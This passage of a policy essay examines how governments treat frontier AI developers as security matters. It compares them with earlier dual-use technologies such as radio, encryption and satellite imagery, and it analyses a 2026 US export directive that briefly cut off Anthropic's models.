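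The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and called the episode another reason for technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a disagreement among researchers about what sovereignty should mean. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a large joint investment in European models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats.

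Some Europeans partly blame Anthropic. Uljan Sharka, who leads the European AI company Domyn, said the American government had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' skill at finding flaws (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). Sharka sells a competing product, but his complaint fits securitisation theory.

As a result, heads of government discussed access to Anthropic's models at a summit, although the company had not asked for the order or refused service to any of them.

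### What dependent states can build

Sovereign AI usually means AI that a state can keep using on its own terms whatever foreign companies and governments do. Politicians use the phrase for anything from a national data centre to a complete domestic industry. Woodward and Rogoyski separate the parts and find that countries with little existing AI capability can afford several of them:

- Running capable open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines, for government and critical infrastructure, costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It protects against a cut-off.
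- National control over data, with the legal power to audit the systems in use, costs comparatively little. It limits what foreigners can see.
- Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or special field costs less than ten million dollars per model.
- Testing models independently and training people to run them costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

The two authors consider these figures rough. They think such countries cannot train frontier models. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and a single run may exceed a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, uses about five megawatts.

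Even wealthy states depend on other countries for AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, yet it still needs American chips. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American.

The EU is harder to judge than Woodward and Rogoyski's general verdict suggests. It hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, which would pay for several clusters of that size, so cost alone doesn't rule it out. But the EU would still have to import the chips, pay about twice the American price for industrial electricity, and attract researchers who can currently do frontier work elsewhere. The French Council wants Europe to try anyway, and recommends reserving part of Europe's public computing for frontier research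 and favouring European suppliers in public contracts. If that succeeded, European governments would gain a supplier that Washington had less power over. They would value the company for that independence, and would probably be reluctant to let foreigners buy it.

### Whether the dependence is shallow

Critics can object that AI models are unusually easy to replace. Most accept ordinary language, so a customer can often send the same request to another company's model. Several developers compete closely, and open-weight models limit what any of them can charge or demand. *Mythos danger false alarm*, from the American think tank CEPA, says that customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for less erratic suppliers and finding cheap Chinese ones. In a survey cited in July by a lobby group for small technology companies, nearly half of the start-ups that responded ran most of their AI work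 on open-weight models. The group was arguing against restrictions on open weights, and start-ups can switch more easily than hospitals, but the survey does show that switching is possible.

Farrell and Newman's theory partly supports the critics. It excludes markets with many suppliers and no need for a shared network, because such markets don't produce hubs. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital gains little when other hospitals use the same AI model. Hosted models resemble hubs only while few companies can supply equally good ones. If many companies can, a government that cuts off foreign customers mainly harms its own exporters, as Macron warned.

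The objection seems right for drafting letters or answering customers' questions. It is weaker for agents that a company has connected to its internal systems, because staff have to test a replacement before they trust it with the same access. It is weakest for rare abilities such as finding difficult flaws, which are also the ones a home government is most likely to restrict. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. That may be true over several years, but as Woodward and Rogoyski reply, a control that fails slowly can still do harm in the meantime.

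Many customers also don't switch when they could. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. In May the French defence company Thales signed a partnership with Google to provide a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. If firms keep choosing the best American product until they lose access to it, low switching costs will protect them less than the critics expect.

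The reaction to the June order also suggests that dependence doesn't have to be deep to cause an international dispute. Fable had been on general sale for only a few days, and customers soon got it back. Heads of government still took up the subject because they were thinking about how much they would depend on such models in a few years. A developer could reassure them by making its product easy to replace, with tested ways to move to a competitor, but it would give up some of the customer loyalty that its investors are paying for.

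## How governments treated earlier dual-use technologies

Hacking, persuasion and dependence all give governments reasons to treat an AI developer as a security matter, but governments have had only a few years to act on them. Governments have dealt with radio, computers, encryption and satellites for much longer. Armed forces and businesses both wanted these technologies, and private companies supplied most of them, so their history is a better test of P2, the claim that states treat the holder of such abilities as a security matter.

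Grogan claims that every dual-use technology that "materially alters the calculus of state power" has come under government authority in its national-security uses, regardless of who invented it or what its developers intended. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

Grogan's claim is narrower than it sounds because it covers only use "in national-security applications". An army decides how its soldiers use lorries, but that does not make lorry makers a security matter. Similarly, in Grogan's internet example, the US government runs classified networks that are physically separate from the public internet, but this changed little for companies that sold internet connections to households. A frontier developer could accept Grogan's claim and still expect to serve its other customers without interference.

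To test P2, we have to look at what happened to the companies. The table below compares six technologies on five questions. The cases are American because the United States led in most of these technologies.

| Technology | What it could do | Who held it | The state's instrument | How long it lasted | What became of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance radio, 1919 | Carry messages across oceans without cables | General Electric and a British-controlled company, American Marconi | Persuasion by the Navy, limits on foreign ownership | The Navy's influence faded within a few years, but ownership limits remain | American Marconi's business passed to RCA, which grew into a large consumer company |
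| Atomic energy, 1946 | Destroy cities and, later, generate electricity | The US government and its contractors | State ownership and secrecy | Near-total monopoly until 1954, strict licensing since | Contractors, then licensed reactor builders |
| Fast computers | Run anything from weather forecasts to weapons design | A few American and Japanese makers, later many more | Export licences above a speed limit | Decades, with a limit that kept rising | Ordinary businesses that had to screen some customers |
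| Strong encryption | Hide messages from everyone, including intelligence agencies | Academics, programmers and software firms | A place on the munitions list, then export licences | Strict until the late 1990s, light afterwards | Ordinary businesses |
| Satellite navigation | Guide missiles, ships and motorists | The US armed forces | A degraded civilian signal and the power to deny service | Degradation ended in 2000, the power to deny remains | Receiver makers stayed ordinary businesses |
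| Satellite imagery | Show military bases and farmland | A few licensed American firms | Licences, "shutter control" and bulk purchase | Since the 1990s, with lighter rules from 2020 | Heavily dependent on government contracts |

### Radio and atomic energy

After the First World War, General Electric owned the best transmitter for sending messages across oceans, the Alexanderson alternator. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the British Marconi company offered just over $3 million for 24 of them and wanted exclusive use. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and American naval officers feared it would dominate radio too. Josephus Daniels, the Navy Secretary, wanted the government to own radio outright but couldn't get Congress to agree.

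In April 1919 two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in New York. They appealed to the directors' patriotism and said that President Wilson was interested in the matter. The directors replied that they had a duty to their shareholders to recover development costs of more than $1 million and that no American company could afford the machines, but they voted to end the talks with Marconi.

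General Electric then needed a customer, so it bought the British shareholding in American Marconi and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. The British directors sold reluctantly, partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. RCA's articles barred foreigners from serving as directors or officers and limited them to 20 per cent of the voting stock. ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake in TikTok's US business would have been just within that limit. RCA also asked the president to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. Bullard got the job and, according to Howeth, attended 29 of 32 meetings.

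No statute or formal order required any of this, although the government still held the radio stations it had taken over during the war. British Marconi nevertheless lost its American business because it was British, which counts as exclusion at level 3. General Electric's shareholders did much better. Their company had even asked for a government charter that would make RCA a monopoly. Naval officers helped draft the charter, but Daniels hesitated and the company went ahead without him.

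After that, the Navy's control over radio policy declined quickly. Within two and a half years RCA's chairman, Owen Young, said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio. In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its owners under antitrust law, and in 1932 General Electric had to agree to give up its stake. By then RCA's main trouble with the government was an ordinary antitrust dispute over the kind of monopoly the Navy had encouraged. The limit on foreign ownership has lasted far longer. Under the Communications Act of 1934, foreigners still can't directly own more than a fifth of a company that holds an American broadcasting licence.

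The US government went much further with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private scientist working alone. It also stopped American officials from sharing most of this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Private companies took part as contractors, as DuPont had during the war when it built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and to own the fuel in 1964.

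The 1946 state monopoly on atomic energy is level 4, and people who expect governments to take over AI often cite it. But atomic energy then had few uses outside weapons and research. No bank or hospital depended on a supplier of plutonium, so the monopoly took almost nothing away from anyone. AI models are worth watching because they are general-purpose, but for the same reason, a government that took over a frontier developer on the 1946 terms would have to run a service for millions of customers or cut them off.

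*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment, because each needs an input that is difficult to produce and that governments could regulate. The comparison works fairly well for advanced chips but less well for a trained model, which is a file that can be copied.

### Faster computers and a rising limit

The US government worried about fast computers because they helped with designing weapons, breaking codes and managing battles. But their importance was easy to overstate. The designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress. Computers mattered more to a country that already had test data, because simulations could replace some of its nuclear tests and hide its progress.

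The government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By early 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, about 974 times as high. The typical new desktop computer of 2004 managed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit, so that rule would have treated it as a supercomputer.

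From 1996, US rules on computer exports sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell to Western Europe and Japan without a licence. For Russia, China, India and Pakistan, they needed one for computers above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) if the buyer was military, and above 7,000 if it was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, found that licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. In exchange, manufacturers took over the government's work of screening customers and keeping records of them.

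Some buyers evaded export controls. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers after the United States had refused to approve such exports. American officials wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation they settled for Russia moving the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer that turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997 did come back. In both cases officials could at least find the computers and argue about where they should be, which nobody can do with a copied file.

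GAO reported in 2000 that the government had raised the export limits for computers because it believed the machines had become too widely available to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the latest increase and found that only one company was selling computers at the new limit by early 2002, although the government had said ten would be. Officials had begun their review after a letter from a coalition of computer companies, and they had relied on what the industry told them. The State Department argued that buyers could link smaller computers together anyway, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked computers weren't as capable as a single fast one.

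The speed limit rose because the technology spread and because companies argued effectively that it had. Ding and Dafoe's theory would recommend raising the limit as the market changed. This history might reassure a frontier developer, since it suggests that companies can negotiate how governments treat them. Congress, however, often resisted loosening the controls. It passed a law that required companies to notify the government of many sales and the president to justify each increase. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls altogether but had to keep them because of that law.

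IBM and Sun remained ordinary businesses for most purposes because export controls treated their fastest computers differently from the rest. A small computer needed no licence except for export to a few embargoed countries, and only the fastest machines involved the security agencies. A frontier AI developer can also sell its older models more freely than its newest, but it needs the newest to stay at the frontier.

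### Encryption

Strong encryption alarmed governments because their intelligence agencies would lose the ability to read foreign messages if foreigners could buy it. The US government therefore listed encryption products as munitions, alongside weapons.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP that let anyone encrypt email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the government hadn't tried to stop exports of printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

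Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he would need a licence for the program, the academic paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. He sued the government. Authority over non-military encryption moved to the Commerce Department in 1996. Under its rules, posting code on the internet counted as an export if a foreigner could read it, but publishing the same code on paper generally didn't.

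In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing system restrained speech before publication. Officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and no court could review a refusal. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became settled law.

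The same argument would be weaker for a developer that publishes its model's weights. The judges stressed that source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans." Nobody reads a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The ruling would help the developer of a hosted model even less, because that developer publishes nothing.

The government relented in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export any encryption product to individuals and firms abroad, and retail products to foreign governments. In October the bureau removed a 30-day waiting period for exports to the EU and eight other countries. Some licensing and reporting requirements remained, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) revised them a decade later.

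Writers disagree about whether the controls worked. Woodward and Rogoyski say they failed, because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts them as a success that slowed the spread of encryption to adversarial states. Both may be partly right. The controls didn't stop anyone determined to have strong encryption, since PGP was free. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and in the 1990s American companies sold foreigners weakened versions, including web browsers with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. The versions sold at home had 128-bit keys, which had far too many possible values for anyone to try, since each extra bit doubles the number.

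That delay weakened security long after the rules had changed. Software makers kept supporting the weak keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including American ones, into using them.

Encryption is also an awkward example for Grogan. He lists it among the technologies that governments brought under their authority, but acknowledges in the same passage that it then spread beyond regulators' reach. If even a failed attempt at control supports his claim, almost no evidence could count against it.

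### Navigation and imagery from space

The US military built the Global Positioning System and has always owned it, so the government didn't have to take control of a company. The government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Firms that made receivers for drivers and hikers faced export rules on a few products, such as receivers that worked at missile speeds, but otherwise operated normally.

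Other governments reacted to the mere possibility that the United States might switch off the GPS signal. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise that Europe did this despite decades of alliance with Washington, because assurances between states are never fully credible. They expect assurances about AI to be even less credible, since its suppliers also answer to shareholders and creditors. Europe had other motives too, including jobs in its space industry, so fear of losing access doesn't explain the whole expense. EU ministers approved Galileo in 2002, but it didn't offer its first services until December 2016.

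Commercial satellite imagery is more like AI, because private companies own the satellites. American firms need a government licence to operate one, and from the 1990s their licences let the government order them to stop taking or selling pictures of a particular area, a power officials call shutter control. In 1999 an American company, Space Imaging, launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across.

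When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, its mapping agency bought exclusive rights to Space Imaging's Ikonos satellite pictures of the region instead of using shutter control to restrict them. It paid about $1.9 million a month and kept the rights for about two months, during which journalists and aid organisations couldn't buy the pictures. News organisations might have sued over an order, but they would have had no such case against the government as a customer. The purchase is hard to place among the five levels because it was an ordinary commercial contract with the effect of an exclusion order. It worked because hardly anyone else sold such pictures.

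The imagery companies then came to rely on US government security work for most of their business. In 2010 a US intelligence agency gave the two main American suppliers ten-year contracts worth up to $7.3 billion. When budget cuts threatened one of the contracts, the two companies merged. In 2020 the US loosened its rules for American companies whose images are no better than those sold abroad, and these companies now face few conditions. The strictest conditions apply to capabilities that no one else offers.

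### The technologies such lists leave out

Electricity changed what states could do at least as much as radio did. Weapons factories ran on it, and Ding and Dafoe class it as strategic. Yet American power companies mostly dealt with commissions that set their prices, which is level 0. One exception came during the First World War, when the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the production of nitrates for explosives. Britain and France nationalised electricity after the Second World War, but mainly to rebuild and plan their economies, so state ownership alone doesn't show that a company was a security matter.

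Databases are an even clearer example. Oracle, one of the largest suppliers, took its name from a CIA project that its founders had worked on, and the CIA was one of its first customers. Armed forces now use databases to manage supplies, personnel and intelligence. Oracle has had to obey sanctions like any other exporter, but it has sold databases for almost fifty years without a government deciding, customer by customer, who may have them. Ministries and companies widely adopted spreadsheets after 1979, and the makers of spreadsheets had even less to do with security agencies.

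Google was an international security matter in some respects, but the American government used it as a source of information and didn't restrict who could search. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that the US National Security Agency was obtaining foreign users' data from Google and other internet companies, which had to hand it over under secret orders. China has blocked Google for years.

Grogan's examples include none of these technologies, which suggests a problem with how the examples were chosen. If a writer picks cases because governments took control of the technology, every case will end in government control. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. A doctor who saw only people hospitalized by falls might likewise conclude that every fall breaks a bone.

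Suppose that twenty technologies changed the power of states, and that governments took control of six, or 30 per cent. A list of only those six would show government control in every case. The list would look the same if there had been two hundred such technologies, though the rate would then be 3 per cent. We can use such a list to learn how governments take control, and with which instruments, but not how often they do it.

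Defenders of the universal claim could reply that spreadsheets never altered the power of states, which may be true, but the same reply is hard to maintain for electricity. They also need a way to decide which technologies count before they look at what governments did, because if government control is itself the evidence that a technology mattered, the claim is true by definition. Or they could limit the claim to control "in national-security applications", since armies do control their own generators and databases. That narrower claim holds, but it no longer supports P2 because it doesn't cover the suppliers.

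A fairer sample would start from importance. The nine main examples in which Ding and Dafoe illustrate their theory come close, because they chose them to show why assets matter to states. The results are mixed:

- The US government decides who may buy stealth fighters, and it restricts exports of military aircraft engines and advanced microchips.
- Radar and nitrates came under tight control in wartime.
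- The US government ran the railroads from December 1917 to March 1920 and then gave them back to their owners.
- Electricity suppliers, platinum producers and American social networks have mostly remained ordinary businesses, though TikTok did not.

These nine examples are a small, non-random sample, but they suggest that government control is normal for military products and in wartime, and much less common for general-purpose technologies in peacetime. Public examples also tend to understate control, because outsiders can't distinguish a company under secret government instructions from one the state has left alone. Under a 1951 law, for instance, the US government can order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and several thousand such orders are in force.

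Leung (2019) argues in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* that strategic general-purpose technologies go through a life cycle, in which the state, firms and researchers each have their own goals, resources and constraints. Control can loosen as well as tighten over a life cycle, so this account fits radio and computers better than one in which every technology reaches the same outcome.

Even the cases that favour P2 mostly support a modest version of it. Governments set conditions on the customers of computer makers, software firms and imagery companies, which is level 2. They used compulsion less often and for special reasons, such as foreign ownership in radio or the narrow, destructive use of atomic energy. They usually restricted the fastest computers, the strongest encryption keys or the sharpest images, and let the rest of the company's trade continue. A frontier developer resembles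 an electricity company in the range of its customers, but its product can search for a way into a bank's systems by itself, which electricity cannot do. Governments have little experience with a product that is as general as electricity and also contains the ability they want to restrict.

### What made control last

Governments kept tight control of atomic energy because making fissile material takes enormous plants, rare materials and years of work, and other states can often detect the effort. They lost control of encryption because a program is text and can be copied for free. Most technologies fall between these two. Control lasts longer when the technology is physical, when few places produce it, and when a newcomer would need a lot of money to start.

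These conditions can change. In 1919 the Navy cared about the Alexanderson alternator because nothing else could send messages across an ocean so reliably. During the 1920s engineers learned to do this with shortwave radio, which used much cheaper equipment, and the alternators became obsolete. Computers remained physical objects, but so many factories eventually made them that only the fastest were worth controlling.

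For export controls to work, supplier countries also have to agree on them. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee whose members could block one another's sales. McLoughlin and Fergusson judge that it worked, since Soviet technology turned out to be in a woeful state, though the Soviet economy's other problems may also have contributed. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to keep out. Under the looser arrangement that replaced it, each government decides for itself, so one may sell what another has refused to sell.

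*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI chips, arguing that governments can monitor them largely because manufacturing advanced chips is complex and happens in few places. It also proposes banning research into new chipmaking methods that nobody could track, and warns that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. Control over radio and computers weakened in the same ways.

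Control over a hosted model is highly concentrated because the model runs in large data centres owned by a handful of companies. A government can have it withdrawn in a day, as it could with the navigation signal, and faster than officials could recover a computer from Russia. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the June order restricted access to a running service. But the model is also a file, so it can be copied in a way that a reactor or satellite cannot. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, control passes overnight from a few companies to anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it.

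An open-weight model is closer to encryption, because nobody can recall the copies. A model as large as Kimi K3 is somewhat easier to control than PGP, which ran on a home computer. Most people who download such a model have to rent machines to run it properly, and a government could put conditions on the firms that rent them out. Smaller open-weight models already run on ordinary computers. Today's large models will become easier to run as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, much as desktops came to match the supercomputer of 1992.

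Training the next frontier model will still take concentrated chips, a great deal of electricity and billions of dollars, whether or not its developer plans to publish it. A government that can't recall an open-weight model can therefore still reach the company training its successor. Similarly, Zimmermann's program had spread too widely to be recalled within days, but prosecutors could still reach him, and they investigated him for three years before dropping the case.

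## US control over who may use frontier models

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to keep the weights of powerful AI models from leaving the country, but dropped it within four months. In 2026 it turned to the question of who may use models whose weights stay on American computers.

### From a rule about weights to an order about testing

The Biden administration published the weights rule in its last week in office. A new entry on the Commerce Department's control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except open-weight models. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that total. A developer had to get a licence before sending such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. The rule did not restrict foreign customers' use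 of hosted models, since those customers never receive the weights.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A year later, Mayer Brown still described the rule as being under a policy of non-enforcement. Meanwhile, the government relied mostly on testing agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had taken over agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from its predecessor, and it widened the programme in May 2026.

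*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces officials' worries about hacking to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described its skill at finding flaws. In late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on AI, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. In earlier drafts, the administration had asked developers for 90 days of early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It asked for 30 days in the final version.

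Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the score above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model would qualify, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The government's access comes before the partners', so the general public may wait longer than a month.

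A developer could have worked out, before spending anything on training, whether it would pass 10^26 operations. It can't do this with a classified test, so it has to ask. However, the test measures the ability that officials care about, while computing power is only a rough sign of it.

Under the same order, agencies are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models to defend themselves. So the government wanted both to hold these models back and to spread them, and those aims are consistent only if it has some say in who gets the models first.

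Trump's order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only the authority officials can draw from that section, and doesn't promise developers that no such requirement will follow. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

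### The Anthropic directive, step by step

Reports on the directive sometimes confuse the models. Mythos Preview came out in April. According to DW, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both came out on 9 June, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. Fable 5 is essentially the Mythos model with safeguards added. The government acted three days after the June release, not two months after it, as implied by an overview on the legal news site Mondaq that dates Mythos 5 to April.

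In those three days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that the company's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so rivalry is an unlikely motive, although Amazon also develops its own models.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, addressed to Dario Amodei, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The licence requirement for every "foreign person" was to last "until further notice", according to the letter's text in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, also relying on Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick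 threatened prosecution as well.

The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person in California is treated as if it had sent the technology to that person's home country. A "foreign person" is someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not her colleague with a green card. In its public statement, Anthropic used the term "foreign nationals", which covers a slightly larger group.

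That difference didn't matter that evening, because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart, or either of them from Americans. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply and "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic risked criminal charges if it let foreigners through, so it cut off everyone, which lost it revenue and annoyed its customers.

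Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects this information, it could obey another such order by cutting off only foreign users. That would give American users less reason to complain and foreign governments more.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that intense daily talks took place in the two weeks before the letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter listed the approved organisations in an annex and credited Anthropic with agreeing to work with the government on standards and releases. The exemption covered the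 partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 remained offline.

The less restricted model thus became available again before the safer one. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models, because they could check a list of organisations but not the general public.

The Commerce Department revoked the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions later that month. The licence requirement had ended, but the limit on access to Mythos 5 remained as a term of the settlement. This partly fits Leicht's prediction that restrictions begin as overreach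 and then survive in a smaller form.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

The government has said little in public to justify the directive. In his letter, Lutnick cited laws against helping the military intelligence services of adversaries but didn't explain why he was applying them to these two models. An unnamed senior White House official, quoted in Politico and cited by the Atlantic Council, said the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. He said no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

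Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had worked with government testers for weeks before the launch, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. The demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that Fable's demonstrated abilities were not unusual.

Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic was describing the weeks before the launch and the White House official was describing a few hours on one day. Neither side has published the exchange, so it is unclear what the officials begged Anthropic to do. Its refusal is hard to defend if they wanted it to close a specific gap, but easy to understand if they wanted it to withdraw a product over a gap that its competitors' models shared.

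According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in the settlement to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. None of these terms required it to keep Fable off the market. If officials wanted only these promises, a worldwide shutdown seems a drastic way to get them, though the threat of one may have made Anthropic agree more quickly.

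In the government's defence, the review process that Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet. Officials who believed the danger was urgent had to use a power they already had, and export control was one that could take effect the same evening.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Customers and lawyers have questioned whether the Commerce Department had that power. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind dual-use controls, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence if an item might otherwise reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

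Lutnick's use of them raises several problems:

- **The item.** Export law covers goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not say which item the models were needed for.
- **The export.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. The opinions are still on its website. A foreigner who uses Fable gets an answer and nothing else.
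- **The destination.** The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the directive covered the whole world, allies included.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the authority now. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators also pass laws to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

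The government's best reply is probably that the model's output crosses the border even though the weights stay in the United States. If a foreign user asks for working attack code and gets it, something that export law might cover has left the country. Mayer Brown similarly reads BIS as having been concerned with offensive output rather than with AI models as such. But this argument would only support controls on certain answers. The same user would not need a licence to have a letter translated, and Lutnick's directive did not distinguish between the two uses.

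Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the argument from that worry to a worldwide ban is weak.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has asked a federal court to strike down the directive as beyond the department's authority. Anthropic chose to negotiate. The court may never decide whether the department had that authority, because judges are often reluctant to rule on an order that the government has already withdrawn. Members of Congress also questioned the directive on 18 June, calling it a significant new use of export powers in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

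Doubt about the legality of such a restriction does little to protect a company. The Commerce Department had published nothing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and according to the Harvard Law Review, outsiders didn't know the legal basis for its action until Bloomberg printed its letter on 16 June. Fable was back on sale within three weeks, but a company that expected to win in court would still have lost its product for most of that time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers abroad had no contractual remedy.

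BIS could have published such a control. Mayer Brown mentions a temporary category on the control list, 0Y521, which lets the bureau publish technical limits for a new technology before it has worked out a permanent rule. Every developer would then know which abilities needed a licence. Hostile governments would also know, which may be one reason to prefer a private letter, although this letter reached the newspapers within four days.

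### The limited release of GPT-5.6

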